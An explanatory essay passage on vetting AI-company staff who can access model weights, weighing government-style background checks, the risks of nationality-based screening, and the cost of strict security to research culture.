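Gekker and colleagues propose adapting the US government's background checks for AI staff who handle weights or other sensitive material. Commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past jobs, while government investigators also look at finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and social media. AI companies could put staff through the full clearance process or only parts of it, such as the check for links to foreign intelligence. The experts ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness.

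Financial checks could identify a technician with debts, but they would have been less useful against Linwei Ding, who took Google's files while planning his own company. Repeated checks would help with people who change after they join. Martin and Mercer found this to be the more common pattern among known insiders.

A company's vetting files would be a tempting target. Jeffrey recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including forms on which applicants had listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A thief with a company's files would know which staff were vulnerable, and so would be much more likely to find an accomplice.

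Much of the political argument is about nationality. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, according to Mint. Some Trump administration officials call the employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness. Amy Kremer of the campaign group Humans First calls it a threat to national security because AI companies hold sensitive information (Mint, *AI national security threat*). Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based vetting would let American companies keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad.

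Nationality is a poor screening test by itself. If a company has 1,000 foreign employees and two are spies, excluding all 1,000 removes 998 honest people. A nationality test would also miss people like Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow and said he did it for the money. Some governments can pressure an employee by threatening relatives who live there, but a company can offer the employee help and limit their access to weights instead of refusing to hire them.

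Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict security rules can delay research and make a company less attractive to talented people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection for research methods to include limits on researchers' travel and communication. AI companies have kept a fairly open culture partly because it attracts staff and helps them produce new ideas. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that leaders in such a close race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is an argument for putting the strictest rules on the few people who can copy weights, without adding restrictions for most researchers.

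Vetting that singles out foreign-born staff could also make some of them easier to recruit. Kruger's crackdown on insiders led to accusations of racial discrimination. An honest engineer who feels suspected because of their nationality may be more willing to listen to someone trying to recruit them. A company would probably cause less resentment if it applied the same checks to everyone with the same access and explained why.
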